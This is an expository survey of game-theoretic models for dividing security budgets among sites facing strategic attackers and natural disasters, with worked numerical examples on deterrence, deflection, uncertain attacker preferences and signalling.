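In *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier (2023) give a numerical example of how much more expensive hardening can become. They divide a budget of 100 units between a city with ten assets and a city with one. The best allocation gives the first city almost 97 units and leaves both with the same expected damage from an attack, 1.94. At that point, reducing the damage slightly more costs about 24 times as much in the first city as in the second, partly because most of the first city's assets are also more valuable.

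Shared defences can also change which sites receive money. In the earlier example of four sites worth 100, 60, 40 and 10, a defender with 110 units and no border funded the first three sites and held the attacker's expected payoff to 30. If it can also buy the border defence described above, it does best to spend 70 on the border, 40 on site 1 and nothing on sites 2 and 3. This lowers the attacker's payoff from reaching site 1 to 60, the same as site 2. Only one attacker in eight gets through the border, so the expected payoff falls to 7.5.

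#### What a border cannot stop

These results depend heavily on how well the shared defence works. A border stops only attackers who have to cross it. Suppose that, in the case with four equally valuable sites, a quarter of potential attackers are already inside the country. Then *q* cannot fall below a quarter, however much the defender spends on the border. The best border spending drops from 30 to about 13, and 17.8% of a site's value remains at risk. A defender that overlooked this and kept to the even split would leave 20.7% at risk.

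Other shared measures work wherever the attacker starts. Keohane and Zeckhauser's *Ecology of Terror Defense* (2003) treats the capacity for terror as a stock that produces harm, as a stock of pollutants does. An operation that shrinks the stock makes an attack less likely everywhere, including at sites the defender has not thought to list.

Multiplying *q* by θ also assumes that the attacker must breach two separate barriers. *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (Hausken, 2014) models these barriers as contests in which both sides exert effort. In one version, the attacker must win a contest over the shared defence before it can fight over individual assets. As long as the odds do not respond too sharply to differences in effort, the defender prefers two layers and the attacker prefers one. Yolmeh and colleagues note that Hausken also studied systems in which general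 and special protection add up to a single layer. The attacker then has only one barrier to breach, so the simple product no longer applies.

A country has more than one border to strengthen. Yolmeh and colleagues observe that extra security at a port of entry mainly helps the areas near it, and an emergency service may cover only one city. They therefore let the defender choose among many shared defences, each covering some of the cities or some of the assets within a city. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer that covers its target, so the breach probabilities multiply as before.

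In the researchers' simulations, spending shifts from hardening individual assets to shared protection as the number of assets in each city grows, until the shares level off. As the number of cities grows, national defences get more of the budget and city-wide defences get less, while spending on hardening first rises and then falls. But the pattern for city-wide defences and hardening changed when the researchers made city-wide defences slightly more cost-effective. A government would therefore need good estimates of what each measure achieves before relying on such a model for the details of a budget. The models also leave out politics, including any wish to fund defences that voters can see.

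### Threats that do not choose

Spending on natural disasters with known, fixed probabilities should follow the usual economic rule that each unit of money goes where probability times marginal return is highest.

The four sites are again worth 100, 60, 40 and 10, and one disaster will strike one of them, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. One unit of money lowers the damage at any site by 1, so it lowers the expected loss by 0.1 at site 1 and by 0.4 at site 4. With a budget of 60, the defender spends 10 units to make site 4 completely safe, then 40 to do the same for site 3, and the last 10 on site 2, which leaves nothing for site 1, the most valuable.

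The table compares this with the minmax allocation from the basic model and with a division in proportion to the sites' values.

| Allocation | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Expected loss from the disaster | Strategic attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 100 |
| Best against the disaster | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Best against the attacker | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |
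| Proportional to value | 28.6 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 27.1 | 71.4 |

The best protection against the disaster does not reduce a strategic attacker's payoff. The attacker would strike site 1 and gain 100, the same as if the defender had spent nothing.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derive both solutions, assuming that damage falls linearly with spending. The defender should concentrate on the priority sites where money has the most impact when the threat is chance, whereas against an adversary it should spread the money to lower the damage at whichever sites are most exposed. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion, which comes second on both measures in the table.

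"Spreading" the money can mean funding fewer sites. In the example, the defender funds two sites against the attacker and three against the disaster. The relevant difference is how fully it protects each site. In their 2012 paper on several resources, Golany and colleagues prove that a defender with one resource and fixed probabilities always has a best allocation that leaves at most one site partly protected, since it can finish one site before starting the next. The equalising rule leaves every funded site partly protected.

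A defender that doubts its disaster probabilities may still have a reason to use the minmax allocation. No site can lose more than 50 under it, so the expected loss from one disaster cannot exceed 50 whatever the probabilities are. With the allocation designed for the disaster, the loss would be 100 if site 1 were certain to be hit. The same comparison matters for attackers who are only partly strategic and sometimes choose almost at random.

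### One budget for both threats

Most governments face both terrorism and natural disasters. If each defence works against only one of them, the defender has to compare what the next unit of spending would achieve in each use. Zhuang and Bier find that a defender who spends on both should equalise the marginal returns, which they describe as similar to Powell's result for a sequential game. The defender has to allow for an attacker's reaction only when estimating the return on spending against terrorism.

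Suppose that the same disaster is certain to happen next year, there is also a one in four chance of an attack, and the two losses add up. Spending against the attack must start at site 1, where each unit lowers the expected loss by 0.25. Each unit spent on disaster protection lowers it by 0.4 at site 4, 0.3 at site 3 and 0.2 at site 2. With a budget of 60, the defender spends 50 units on disaster protection at sites 4 and 3, and the last 10 on protecting site 1 from attack. The expected loss is then 44.5.

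Now suppose that every unit works against both threats, as reinforcing a bridge might. The best allocation is quite different:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defences: against attack | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Separate defences: against disaster | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 44.5 |
| Spending that works against both | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 42 |

A unit spent at site 1 now lowers the expected loss from an attack by 0.25 and from a disaster by 0.1. The total of 0.35 is more than the 0.3 available at site 3, so the defender moves 30 units from site 3 to site 1. Money at site 3 could also stop an attack, but the attacker isn't going there, so this doesn't reduce the expected loss. When spending protects against both attacks and disasters, the defender therefore shifts money towards the sites that attract the attacker.

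It stops at 40 because site 1 is then level with site 2 at 60. To lower the attacker's payoff further, the defender would need to spend a unit on each of them. Those two units would reduce the expected loss by 0.55, compared with 0.6 if spent at site 3.

In the table, a unit that does both jobs costs the same as a unit that does one. In practice, a dual-purpose measure may cost more. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, let the defender buy protection against terrorism, protection against disasters, or "all-hazards" protection against both. When all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender buys only that. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever specialised kind is more cost-effective. Once a unit of all-hazards protection costs more than a unit of each specialised kind combined, the defender stops buying it.

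Defences can overlap in more complicated ways when there are several types of attack. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) represents these overlaps with a matrix of weights that records how effective each type of resource is against each type of attack. The General Lotto game is a relative of Colonel Blotto in which a player's allocation has to meet its budget only on average. Models with a specialised resource for every threat are the special case in which all off-diagonal weights are zero. One of the paper's applications is cybersecurity, where defenders face distinct attacks such as phishing and may have both preventive and reactive resources.

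### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

In Powell's model, the attacker chooses where to strike but not how much effort to put into the attack. In Zhuang and Bier's model, it chooses both, and more effort raises its chance of success and its costs. Attack effort and defence both have diminishing returns.

For a single site, they illustrate the model with the success probability

*P* = *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + *c*)]

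Here *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security the site had to begin with. If a success is worth *u* to the attacker and each unit of effort costs it 1, its best effort is

*a* = √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*)

or zero when this is negative. With *c* = 1 and *u* = 500, values they use in their graphs, the formula gives the results below. The last column shows what a planner would predict by assuming that the attacker's effort never changed.

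| Defensive spending | Attacker's effort | Probability of success | Planner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 11.3 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 11.4 | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

More defence at first makes the attacker try harder. While its effort is greater than the site's total protection, *d* + *c*, an extra unit of defence increases how much an extra unit of effort adds to the chance of success. Once protection exceeds effort, more defence reduces that gain, so the attacker makes less effort, and at 49 units of defence it gives up.

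Zhuang and Bier separate the direct effect of defensive spending, which always lowers the probability of damage, from the indirect effect, which works through the attacker's effort and can raise or lower that probability. In this example the attacker's extra effort never cancels the whole benefit of defence, since the probability of success falls with each row of the table. But the planner overestimates the benefit at moderate spending and underestimates it at high spending.

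With the same formula, more defence at first increases the attacker's effort only if the site's value *u* is above 40*c*. Between 10*c* and 40*c*, more defence only discourages the attacker, and at 10*c* or below, the site never attracts an attack. The problem therefore arises at sites that are very attractive compared with the security they already have.

Even then, the defender should not necessarily pay for complete deterrence. Suppose a successful attack in the example would also cost the defender 500. Deterring the attacker takes 49 units, but the defender minimises its total cost by spending only 11.5, which leaves an expected loss of 25 and a total cost of 36.5. This level of spending also provokes the greatest effort from the attacker, so a defender that judged its policy by that effort would wrongly conclude that it had made a mistake.

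Deterrence is cheaper when the attacker has less to gain. If *u* is 25 and the defender still stands to lose 500, the defender can prevent the attack altogether by visibly spending 1.5 units. If neither side can see the other's choice, the defender spends about 1.3 units and still has an expected loss of about 2.4. Full deterrence is impossible in that version of the game because, if the attacker gave up, the defender would save its money and the attacker would then have a reason to come back.

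Moving first can benefit the attacker as well as the defender. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang also consider a terrorist that commits before the defender does. In their model, a side with sufficiently low costs compared with its opponent prefers to move first and can deter the other completely. The other side would prefer to avoid that game, so the two often disagree about the best order of moves.

#### How a second site can favour disaster protection

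The defender in Zhuang and Bier's model buys protection against both attacks and natural disasters. If each unit of spending costs the defender the same regardless of total spending, the attacker's behaviour does not affect how much the defender should spend on disasters. But if each extra unit costs the defender more as total spending rises, as it would under a tight budget, the two kinds of protection compete for money.

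They illustrate this with a numerical example in which costs rise with the square of total effort or spending, and both sides choose at the same time. With one site, worth 100 to the attacker and 200 to the defender, the defender spends 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing on disasters. They then add a second site, worth 3,000 to the attacker and 150 to the defender. The attacker puts all its effort into the second site. The defender spends 0.5 units there against terrorism and 0.4 units at the first site, all of it on natural disasters. Its total spending falls from 1 to 0.9, even though it has more to protect.

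Zhuang and Bier conclude from this analysis that hardening generally becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, which strengthens the case for disaster protection and all-hazards measures. They suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism relative to natural disasters, but they exempt intelligence and border security from this conclusion. The example with equal sites is consistent with this.

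Zhuang and Bier intended their model to give qualitative insights, since the necessary functions and values are hard to estimate. An attacker's effort can rise or fall as defence increases, so a defender who knows only this cannot tell whether the next unit of spending will provoke the attacker or discourage it. Zhuang and Bier therefore stress that defenders need intelligence on how attackers respond to defences, as well as on which targets attackers prefer.

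### Combined budgets at full scale

Later researchers have tried to make combined budgets practical for whole countries and states. Yolmeh and colleagues put hardening, shared defences and several types of natural disaster into one optimisation problem. The defender minimises

(probability of an attack) × (highest expected damage at any asset) + Σ (probability of each disaster) × (expected damage if it occurs)

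The first term, for attacks, is a maximum because the attacker picks the asset where an attack would hurt the defender most. The second, for natural disasters, is a sum because disasters don't target particular assets. All the spending comes from one budget.

If the success probabilities belong to a broad family that includes most of the functions in this literature, any allocation that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The researchers also found a way to split the national problem into a smaller problem for each city. In tests on 243 randomly generated cases, the largest with 200 cities and 300 assets in each, this method took about a minute on average, compared with almost three minutes for solving the whole problem at once. The complexity that worried the National Research Council in 2010 is therefore less of an obstacle for a model of this kind, but it is still difficult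 to estimate what each defence achieves. The model also leaves out dual-purpose spending, such as hardening a bridge, but the researchers planned to add it.

Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, leave out the strategic attacker so that they can cover more hazards. In their model, Iowa's homeland security department chooses among 52 possible projects to address 16 hazards, including floods, tornadoes, human disease, cyberattacks and bombings. Each hazard has an estimated annual probability and six kinds of consequence, from deaths to closed businesses, which the model converts into dollars. The department chooses the set of projects that reduces the expected cost most within its budget, and one project can reduce several risks.

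The model treats a bombing in the same way as a tornado. The annual probability of a bombing starts at about 2.4%, against 64% for a severe tornado, and every project multiplies it by a number between zero and one. This means no project can make an attack more likely, so the model cannot represent displacement. If stronger defences against bombs led an attacker to try a cyberattack instead, the model would include the lower risk of a bombing but not the higher risk of a cyberattack.

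This omission may matter less for Iowa as a whole than for a counterterrorism budget. Multiplying the study's probabilities by its estimates of deaths gives about 84 expected deaths a year from human disease and about 0.25 from bombings. Even a large error about where or how an attacker would strike would barely change the figure for disease, but it could still lead the department to choose the wrong projects with the money it sets aside for attacks.

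## When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

The equalising rule uses the attacker's values, so a defender that misjudges them can lose badly. Powell addresses this problem in his fourth setting, where the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. Bier developed a fuller model with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. Powell cites their 2005 manuscript, which they published in 2007.

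In its simplest form, an attacker strikes one of two sites. It knows its own gains from success, *G*₁ and *G*₂, but the defender has only a probability distribution over them. That distribution can lean towards the defender's own values, since the attacker may well want to do damage, but it must leave some chance of other values. The attacker sees the vulnerabilities *v*₁ and *v*₂ that result from the spending, and it strikes site 1 if

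*G*₁*v*₁ > *G*₂*v*₂

Let *h* be the probability the defender gives to this inequality. If a successful attack costs the defender *L*₁ or *L*₂, the defender chooses its spending to minimise

*h* *L*₁*v*₁ + (1 − *h*) *L*₂*v*₂

Neither side randomises, because an attacker with given values has one best target and the defender has one best division of its money. But the defender cannot tell which way the inequality will go, so to the defender the attack looks like a random draw with probabilities *h* and 1 − *h*. These probabilities depend on the defender's spending, unlike the probability of a storm.

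The attacker's average values do not determine *h*. Suppose the attacker always gains 10 at site 1, while at site 2 it gains 100 with probability one in five and 1 otherwise. Site 2 is worth about twice as much to it on average, but if the sites are equally vulnerable, it prefers site 1 four times in five. For the same reason, better information about how much the attacker values a site can either raise or lower the amount the defender should spend there.

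### Why the defender hedges

Bier complains that in earlier games, defenders were advised to put all their resources into one defence, or very few. She points out that nobody would spend a whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers may have no smallpox or may fear infecting their own communities. In some earlier models, defenders did hedge by spreading their resources, but only because the models assumed that attackers could see how effective a defence would be at each site without seeing which defences were in place. In Bier's model, defenders hedge because they are unsure of the attacker's aims.

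For an invented example, let successful attacks cost the defender 100 at site 1 and 60 at site 2. Spending *x* on a site gives it a vulnerability of e^(−*x*/20), and the budget is 40. The attacker cares about only one of the sites, and the defender thinks it is site 1 with probability *p*. The expected loss is

100*p* e^(−*x*/20) + 60(1 − *p*) e^(−(40 − *x*)/20)

where *x* is now the spending at site 1. It is smallest when the next unit of money would save equally much at either site, which gives

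*x* = 20 + 10 ln[100*p* / (60(1 − *p*))]

or the nearest possible amount if this falls below 0 or above 40.

| Probability that the attacker wants site 1 | Spending at site 1 | Spending at site 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 36.9 | 17.1 |
| 25% | 14.1 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| 50% | 25.1 | 14.9 | 28.5 |
| 75% | 36.1 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| 90% | 40 | 0 | 18.2 |

When *p* is 50%, the defender spends about 25 units on site 1 and 15 on site 2. At 90%, the defender spends all 40 on site 1, although an attack on site 2 would then certainly succeed. The fortieth unit at site 1 reduces expected loss by about 0.6, while the first unit at site 2 would reduce it by 0.3. With a budget of 40, the defender stops funding site 2 once *p* exceeds about 82%. If *p* is 90%, site 2 gets funding only when the budget exceeds 54.

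Bier and her co-authors also find in their model that leaving a site undefended is more likely to be right when the budget is small and the sites differ widely in value. Bier concludes that smaller American states may deserve little extra protection, even though Congress guarantees them minimum grants.

Both diminishing returns and uncertainty about what the attacker wants affect how the defender divides money between the two sites. If each unit of money removed a constant amount of vulnerability, the defender would finish protecting one site before starting on the other, as in the linear model of natural disasters.

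### How a site can be too secure

An attacker that cares about only one site will not be deflected to the other. Most of the striking results in the 2007 model depend on an attacker that is willing to attack either site.

Suppose instead that the attacker's gains at the two sites are independent and that each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. If site 2 is less vulnerable, the attacker chooses it with probability *v*₂/(2*v*₁). Suppose also that the vulnerability of site 1 stays at 0.5, so that the defender loses 50 on average from an attack there, while the defences at site 2 are improved at no cost.

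| Vulnerability of site 2 | Chance that the attack goes there | Expected loss if it does | Overall expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 24 | 39.6 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | 42.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6 | 45.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

The first improvement helps the defender slightly. Further security, even if free, makes the defender worse off because it diverts attacks from a site where most would fail to one where half succeed.

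A site can be too secure even if it is the one the defender values most. With site 2 fixed at 0.5 instead, the best vulnerability for site 1 is 0.15, and making it perfectly safe raises the expected loss from 27.75 to 30. The reason is general. Letting *v*₁ rise a little changes the expected loss at the rate

*h* *L*₁ + (d*h*/d*v*₁)(*L*₁*v*₁ − *L*₂*v*₂)

The first term is the harm from attacks that were coming to site 1 anyway and now succeed more often. The second term is the effect of attacks moving there from site 2. When site 1 is almost perfectly safe, hardly any attacks come to it, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is negative, because an attack that moves to site 1 will almost certainly fail. Bier concludes that the defender should never make one site perfectly safe unless it can do the same for the other.

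With a budget of 40 to divide, and vulnerability again e^(−*x*/20), the defender facing this attacker spends about 23 at site 1 and 17 at site 2. The attacker then hits site 2 with probability 63%, although the defender's expected loss from an attack is 25.7 there and 31.7 at site 1. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) proves a similar result for an attacker whose private values vary continuously. When the defender protects both sites, the more likely target is the one with the lower expected loss. The game also has an essentially unique equilibrium, so the prediction does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen.

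Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, questions how widely the "too secure" result applies. In his model, the defender is also unsure of the attacker's resources, and an attack's chance of success depends on the efforts of both sides. He finds that in some cases, such as when one site has little value or is expensive to defend, more defence at a barely defended site would let the defender spend less at the other and be no worse off. The two results are compatible because his measure of the defender's welfare includes the money spent, whereas Bier and her co-authors consider damage alone. Hausken shows that deflection need not dominate when defence costs money and attackers differ in strength.

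### Separate owners

If each site has its own owner, an owner who deflects an attack to a neighbour does not bear the loss. Bier and her co-authors compare one defender responsible for every site with separate owners who each pay for their own protection and count only their own damage. The separate owners spend more in total and end up worse off. When one hardens its site, the risk to the others rises and they harden theirs too, which Bier calls a "security race".

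The size of the waste is easy to see when all sites are identical. Suppose the defender loses 100 from a successful attack on any site, the attacker's gains are independent and uniform as before, and vulnerability is again e^(−*x*/20). The defender has no fixed budget, so it aims to minimise spending plus expected loss.

| Number of sites | Spending per site, one defender | Total cost, one defender | Spending per site, separate owners | Total cost, separate owners |
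|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 52.2 | 32.2 | 52.2 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 76.7 | 32.2 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 97.9 | 32.2 | 148.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 32.2 | 180.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 32.2 | 341.9 |

If one owner's site became more vulnerable than the others, the attacker would target it. In this example, each owner therefore spends as much as it would if its site were the only target. An attack on any of the ten sites succeeds only one time in five, but the owners together spend more than three times the value of the damage that a successful attack would do.

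Bier sees the same problem inside governments, where an agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risk it pushes onto other forms of transport. Similarly, building owners without terrorism insurance may spend too much on protection if much of it only moves attacks next door. That would weaken the common objection that insurance gives owners less reason to protect their buildings. An insurer that covers many buildings also has a reason to care whether a measure reduces the total risk.

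Some protection instead makes others safer. A company that keeps viruses off its computers also protects the people it exchanges files with. Owners then tend to spend too little because each relies on the others.

### Too many sites to defend

The table also shows that a single defender with five or more sites does best to protect none of them. It cannot tell the sites apart, so each has a 1/*N* chance of being the target, while the cost of protecting each stays the same. Bier and her co-authors prove that for identical sites, a central defender's best level of spending falls to zero as *N* grows. Separate owners may keep spending, and their combined spending can grow without limit.

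Real sites are not identical, so the model includes one special site alongside the *N* ordinary ones. If the attacker is more likely to choose the special site than any given ordinary one, then with enough sites the defender should act as if only the special site mattered. This can hold even when the defender values it less than the others. If the attacker is no more likely to choose the special site, the defender may do best to leave every site undefended, including the special one, even if it values that site far more than the others.

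Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system in the capital and a great many small ones. The attacker may be torn between attacking the large system for publicity and attacking a small one because it is easier. Small systems are safer partly because there are so many of them that the chance of the attacker picking any particular one is tiny.

Hardening is therefore worthwhile only when there are few attractive targets. Similar arithmetic supports both Zhuang and Bier's advice to favour disaster protection as the number of targets grows and the case for border defence.

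### An attacker that can stay at home

In the analysis so far, the attacker always strikes something. Bier and her co-authors also give it an outside option worth *K*, which can represent the cost of an attack, the retaliation it would provoke, the aid the attacker would lose, or the chance to attack another country. The attacker strikes only if its best expected payoff from doing so exceeds *K*.

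As the outside option improves, defence first becomes more worthwhile and then less necessary. A simple example is a single site worth 100 to both sides, with the same vulnerability function and a known attacker.

| Attacker's outside option | Best defensive spending | Is there an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.2 | yes |
| 10 | 46.1 | no |
| 50 | 13.9 | no |
| 100 | 0 | no |

When the attacker has 5 to lose, deterrence would take about 60 units, so the defender prefers to limit the damage. At 10, deterrence becomes worthwhile, and above that it takes less and less defense. Bier reads the rise in American security spending after September 2001 as a move back up the falling part of this curve, because the attacks revealed that al-Qaeda had less to lose than officials had believed. Allies are at the far end of the curve, since they have so much to lose from attacking each other that they hardly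 defend against it.

The defender can also try to change *K* by threatening retaliation or by offering benefits that an attack would put at risk. Bier thinks this may help more than hardening targets when there are too many to guard.

### Where the probabilities come from

Bier and her co-authors show, for a wide class of distributions, that a site can be too secure, that a site of low enough value should go undefended, and that central control does at least as well as separate owners. These results depend on the attacker being willing to switch targets. In the first example, the attacker cares about only one site, so defending one site cannot deflect an attack to another. No site can then be too secure, and separate owners would choose the same defences as a single defender.

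All the numerical results depend on the assumed distribution, including the split of the budget, the point at which a site drops out, and the value of *K* at which spending starts to fall. The direction of a change can also depend on it. Hausken shows that when the attacker gains resources, the defender may spend more or less, depending on the distribution. In his main example, the defender's effort rises until the attacker's maximum resources reach about 2.3 times the cost of a unit of effort, then falls as the contest becomes too expensive.

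*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) proposes a way to estimate the distribution. Intelligence analysts may be unwilling to say how much weight terrorists put on casualties or publicity, but they can say which cities they think terrorists find most attractive. A technique called probabilistic inversion then finds the range of weights that would produce those rankings. The model also includes an "unobserved attribute" to account for anything the analysts know that the listed attributes omit.

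The researchers tried the method on ten American urban areas with two imaginary experts. For one of them, a model that used only property losses and population put 40% of the weight on the unobserved attribute. Adding air departures and bridge traffic cut this to 18% and shifted the recommended budget towards cities that the expert had ranked highly. A large weight on the unobserved attribute is therefore a warning that the model is missing something. The exercise also shows how much a budget can depend on which attributes the analyst lists. Because the experts were imaginary, it does not test whether real analysts judge terrorists' preferences correctly.

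A defender can also plan without a probability distribution over the attacker's values. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, assume only that the attacker's value for each site lies within some interval. They use robust optimisation, which looks for a decision that still works well if the unknown values turn out badly for the defender. A "budget of uncertainty" limits how much can go wrong at once, and the "price of robustness" is what the defender gives up for this protection. Hausken notes that their defender leaves no site undefended, unlike the defender in the 2007 model.

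In the first example, splitting the money 25.1 to 14.9 makes the expected loss 28.5 whichever site the attacker wants, and no other split has a better worst case. A defender that trusts its 90% estimate that the attacker wants site 1 can put everything there and expect to lose 18.2. That is about 10 less than with the split, but the defender loses 60 if the attacker wants site 2.

The defender may also not know the attacker's attitude to risk. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe object that most models assume an attacker who cares only about average gain, although studies have found some attackers, including terrorist groups, to be risk-averse. Such a group might prefer a likely success at a minor site to a gamble on a major one, even if the gamble is worth slightly more on average.

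### What intelligence is worth

If the defender in the first example learned which site the attacker wanted, it would spend all 40 units there. When both sites are equally likely to be the target, this would reduce the expected loss from 28.5 to 10.8. Without the information, the defender would need almost 79 units to do as well. When one site has a 90% chance of being the target, learning the target would lower the expected loss by only about 5, because the defender is probably guarding the right site already.

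Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, find that the value of information about the attacker first rises and then falls as the defender's budget grows, because a defender with almost no money can do little with the information and one that can protect everything doesn't need it. In one of their cases, with sites worth 0.8 and 0.2, the defender wrongly expects an attack on the lesser site. The value of correcting this mistake rises until the budget reaches 0.2, stays level up to a budget of 0.8, and then falls, reaching zero at 1.

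They also ask whether it is more useful to know what the attacker wants or whether it responds to defences at all. Their strategic attacker shares the defender's values and chooses the best target given the defences. Their nonstrategic attacker attacks its favourite site regardless of the defences, adjusting only its effort. Against a strategic attacker, the defender should make the sites equally attractive to attack. Against a nonstrategic one, it should concentrate its money, ranking each site by its value multiplied by the probability that it is the favourite. In most of their numerical comparisons, learning the attacker's type is worth more than learning its favourite, because a defence designed for one type does poorly against the other. The gap closes when the sites differ greatly in value.

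That ranking results partly from the set-up. The strategic attacker shares the defender's values by assumption, so there is nothing to learn about its preferences, and information about preferences can help only if the attacker is nonstrategic. We can infer little from the comparison about the attacker in the 2007 model, which responds to defences and has aims of its own.

Nikoofal and Gümüs do consider such an attacker in an extension with two sites, where the attacker either shares the defender's values or has the reverse values. They conclude that the defender should always fund the site it values more. This seems to conflict with Powell's theorem. If the defender is nearly certain that the attacker's values are reversed, and has too little money to make the attacker switch targets, the attack will almost surely fall on the site the defender values less, and money spent on the other site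 would then be wasted.

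## When spending reveals which sites are weak

A defender such as a port authority usually knows more about its fences and staffing than an attacker does, and the attacker may try to learn about them by watching where the defender spends money. In Powell's second 2007 paper, the defender has two sites, and only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is.

This is a signalling game. Pawlick (2017) explains in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that the sender in such a game has private information, called its type, which the receiver learns about only from the sender's actions. In equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs must be consistent with the sender's plan. The equilibrium is separating if each type acts differently, which reveals the sender's type, and pooling if all types act alike, which leaves the receiver's initial beliefs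 unchanged.

Signals that are only words achieve little between enemies. *Deception by Design* (2015) analyses a defender who labels each computer as a normal system or a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract intruders. The attacker wants to hit normal systems and the defender wants it to hit honeypots, so no separating equilibrium exists, and in the pooling equilibria the attacker ignores the labels. Powell's problem is harder because spending on a weak site can reveal the weakness but also strengthens the site.

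### A port that may be weak

In this invented example, a port and a bridge are each worth 100 to both players. The defender has four units of money and must spend at least one on each site. The port is equally likely to be weak or sturdy, and only the defender knows which. The attacker sees how the defender divides the money and then strikes once. The table gives the vulnerability of each site, which is also the expected loss from an attack there.

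| Units on port | Units on bridge | Bridge | Sturdy port | Weak port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 25 |

A second unit of money lowers the port's vulnerability by 7 points and a third by 3, whether the port is weak or sturdy. If the attacker knew the port's type, the equalising rule would apply, and the defender would spend three units on a weak port and lose 25, or one unit on a sturdy port and lose 15.

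Suppose instead that both types of defender split the money evenly. The attacker learns nothing from the spending, so it expects (28 + 8)/2 = 18 from the port, the same as from the bridge. If it chooses between them by coin toss, a defender with a weak port loses 23 on average and one with a sturdy port loses 13. Each loses 2 less than if the attacker knew its type.

Neither type gains by departing from the even split:

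- With a weak port, spending three units there means losing 25 wherever the attack falls. Spending one unit leaves the port at 35 and the bridge at 15. An attacker that saw any chance of weakness would strike the port. Even one convinced that the port was sturdy would be indifferent, and a coin toss would then cost the defender 25.
- With a sturdy port, spending one unit there means losing 15 wherever the attack falls. Spending three would leave the port at 5 and the bridge at 25. An attacker with any doubt that the port was weak would strike the bridge, and one without doubt would toss a coin, for an average loss of 15.

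So pooling is an equilibrium. A separating equilibrium would have to use the divisions that are best when the attacker knows the type, three units for the weak port and one for the sturdy one, because each type can guarantee itself 25 or 15 that way. But then one of the two types would want to switch to the even split. If the attacker responds to an even split by striking the port with probability *q*, the expected losses are

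weak port: 18 + 10*q*

sturdy port: 18 − 10*q*

To keep the first type from switching, *q* must be at least 0.7, and to keep the second from switching, it must be at most 0.3. No reply by the attacker can meet both conditions, whatever the attacker believes.

### Why the marginal return decides

The example meets Powell's condition for pooling, which is that the next unit of money lowers a weak site's vulnerability by no more than it would lower a sturdy site's.

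To see why the margin matters, suppose the attacker strikes the port with probability *q*, and the defender moves one more unit there from the bridge. Let *r* be the resulting fall in the port's vulnerability and *s* the rise in the bridge's. With both sites worth 100, the expected loss changes by

100 × [(1 − *q*)*s* − *qr*]

The port's existing vulnerability does not appear in this expression. A defender with a weak port has more to fear from an attack there, but if *r* is the same for both types, moving the unit helps a defender with a weak port no more than one with a sturdy port. The defender with the weak port therefore has no additional reason to spend more, and it has a reason to avoid looking weak. If *r* is smaller for the weak port, it has even less reason to spend more there. It gains more from extra spending than the other type does only if *r* is larger for the weak port.

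Now suppose that spending protects the weak port much more effectively, so that its vulnerability is 85 with one unit, 53 with two and 25 with three, while everything else stays the same. Pooling on the even split fails because the attacker would expect 30.5 from the port and 18 from the bridge, and so would strike the port. A defender who knew the port was weak would then lose 53, when spending three units there would have limited the loss to 25. Pooling on either of the other divisions also fails.

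Separation now works. Suppose the attacker strikes the port one time in four whatever division it sees:

| Units on port | Attacker's belief that the port is weak | Expected loss if weak | Expected loss if sturdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 26.75 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 20 |

A defender does best by spending three units on a weak port and one unit on a sturdy port, so the spending reveals whether the port is weak. The attacker is willing to strike the port one time in four because, given its beliefs, both sites offer it the same expected payoff in every row.

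The middle belief needs some justification because neither type chooses the even split in this equilibrium, so the attacker never gets evidence about which type would. Signalling models usually do not determine such beliefs, but this equilibrium depends on the attacker holding a suitable one. In the original example, the choice of belief made no difference because no belief could have kept both types from deviating.

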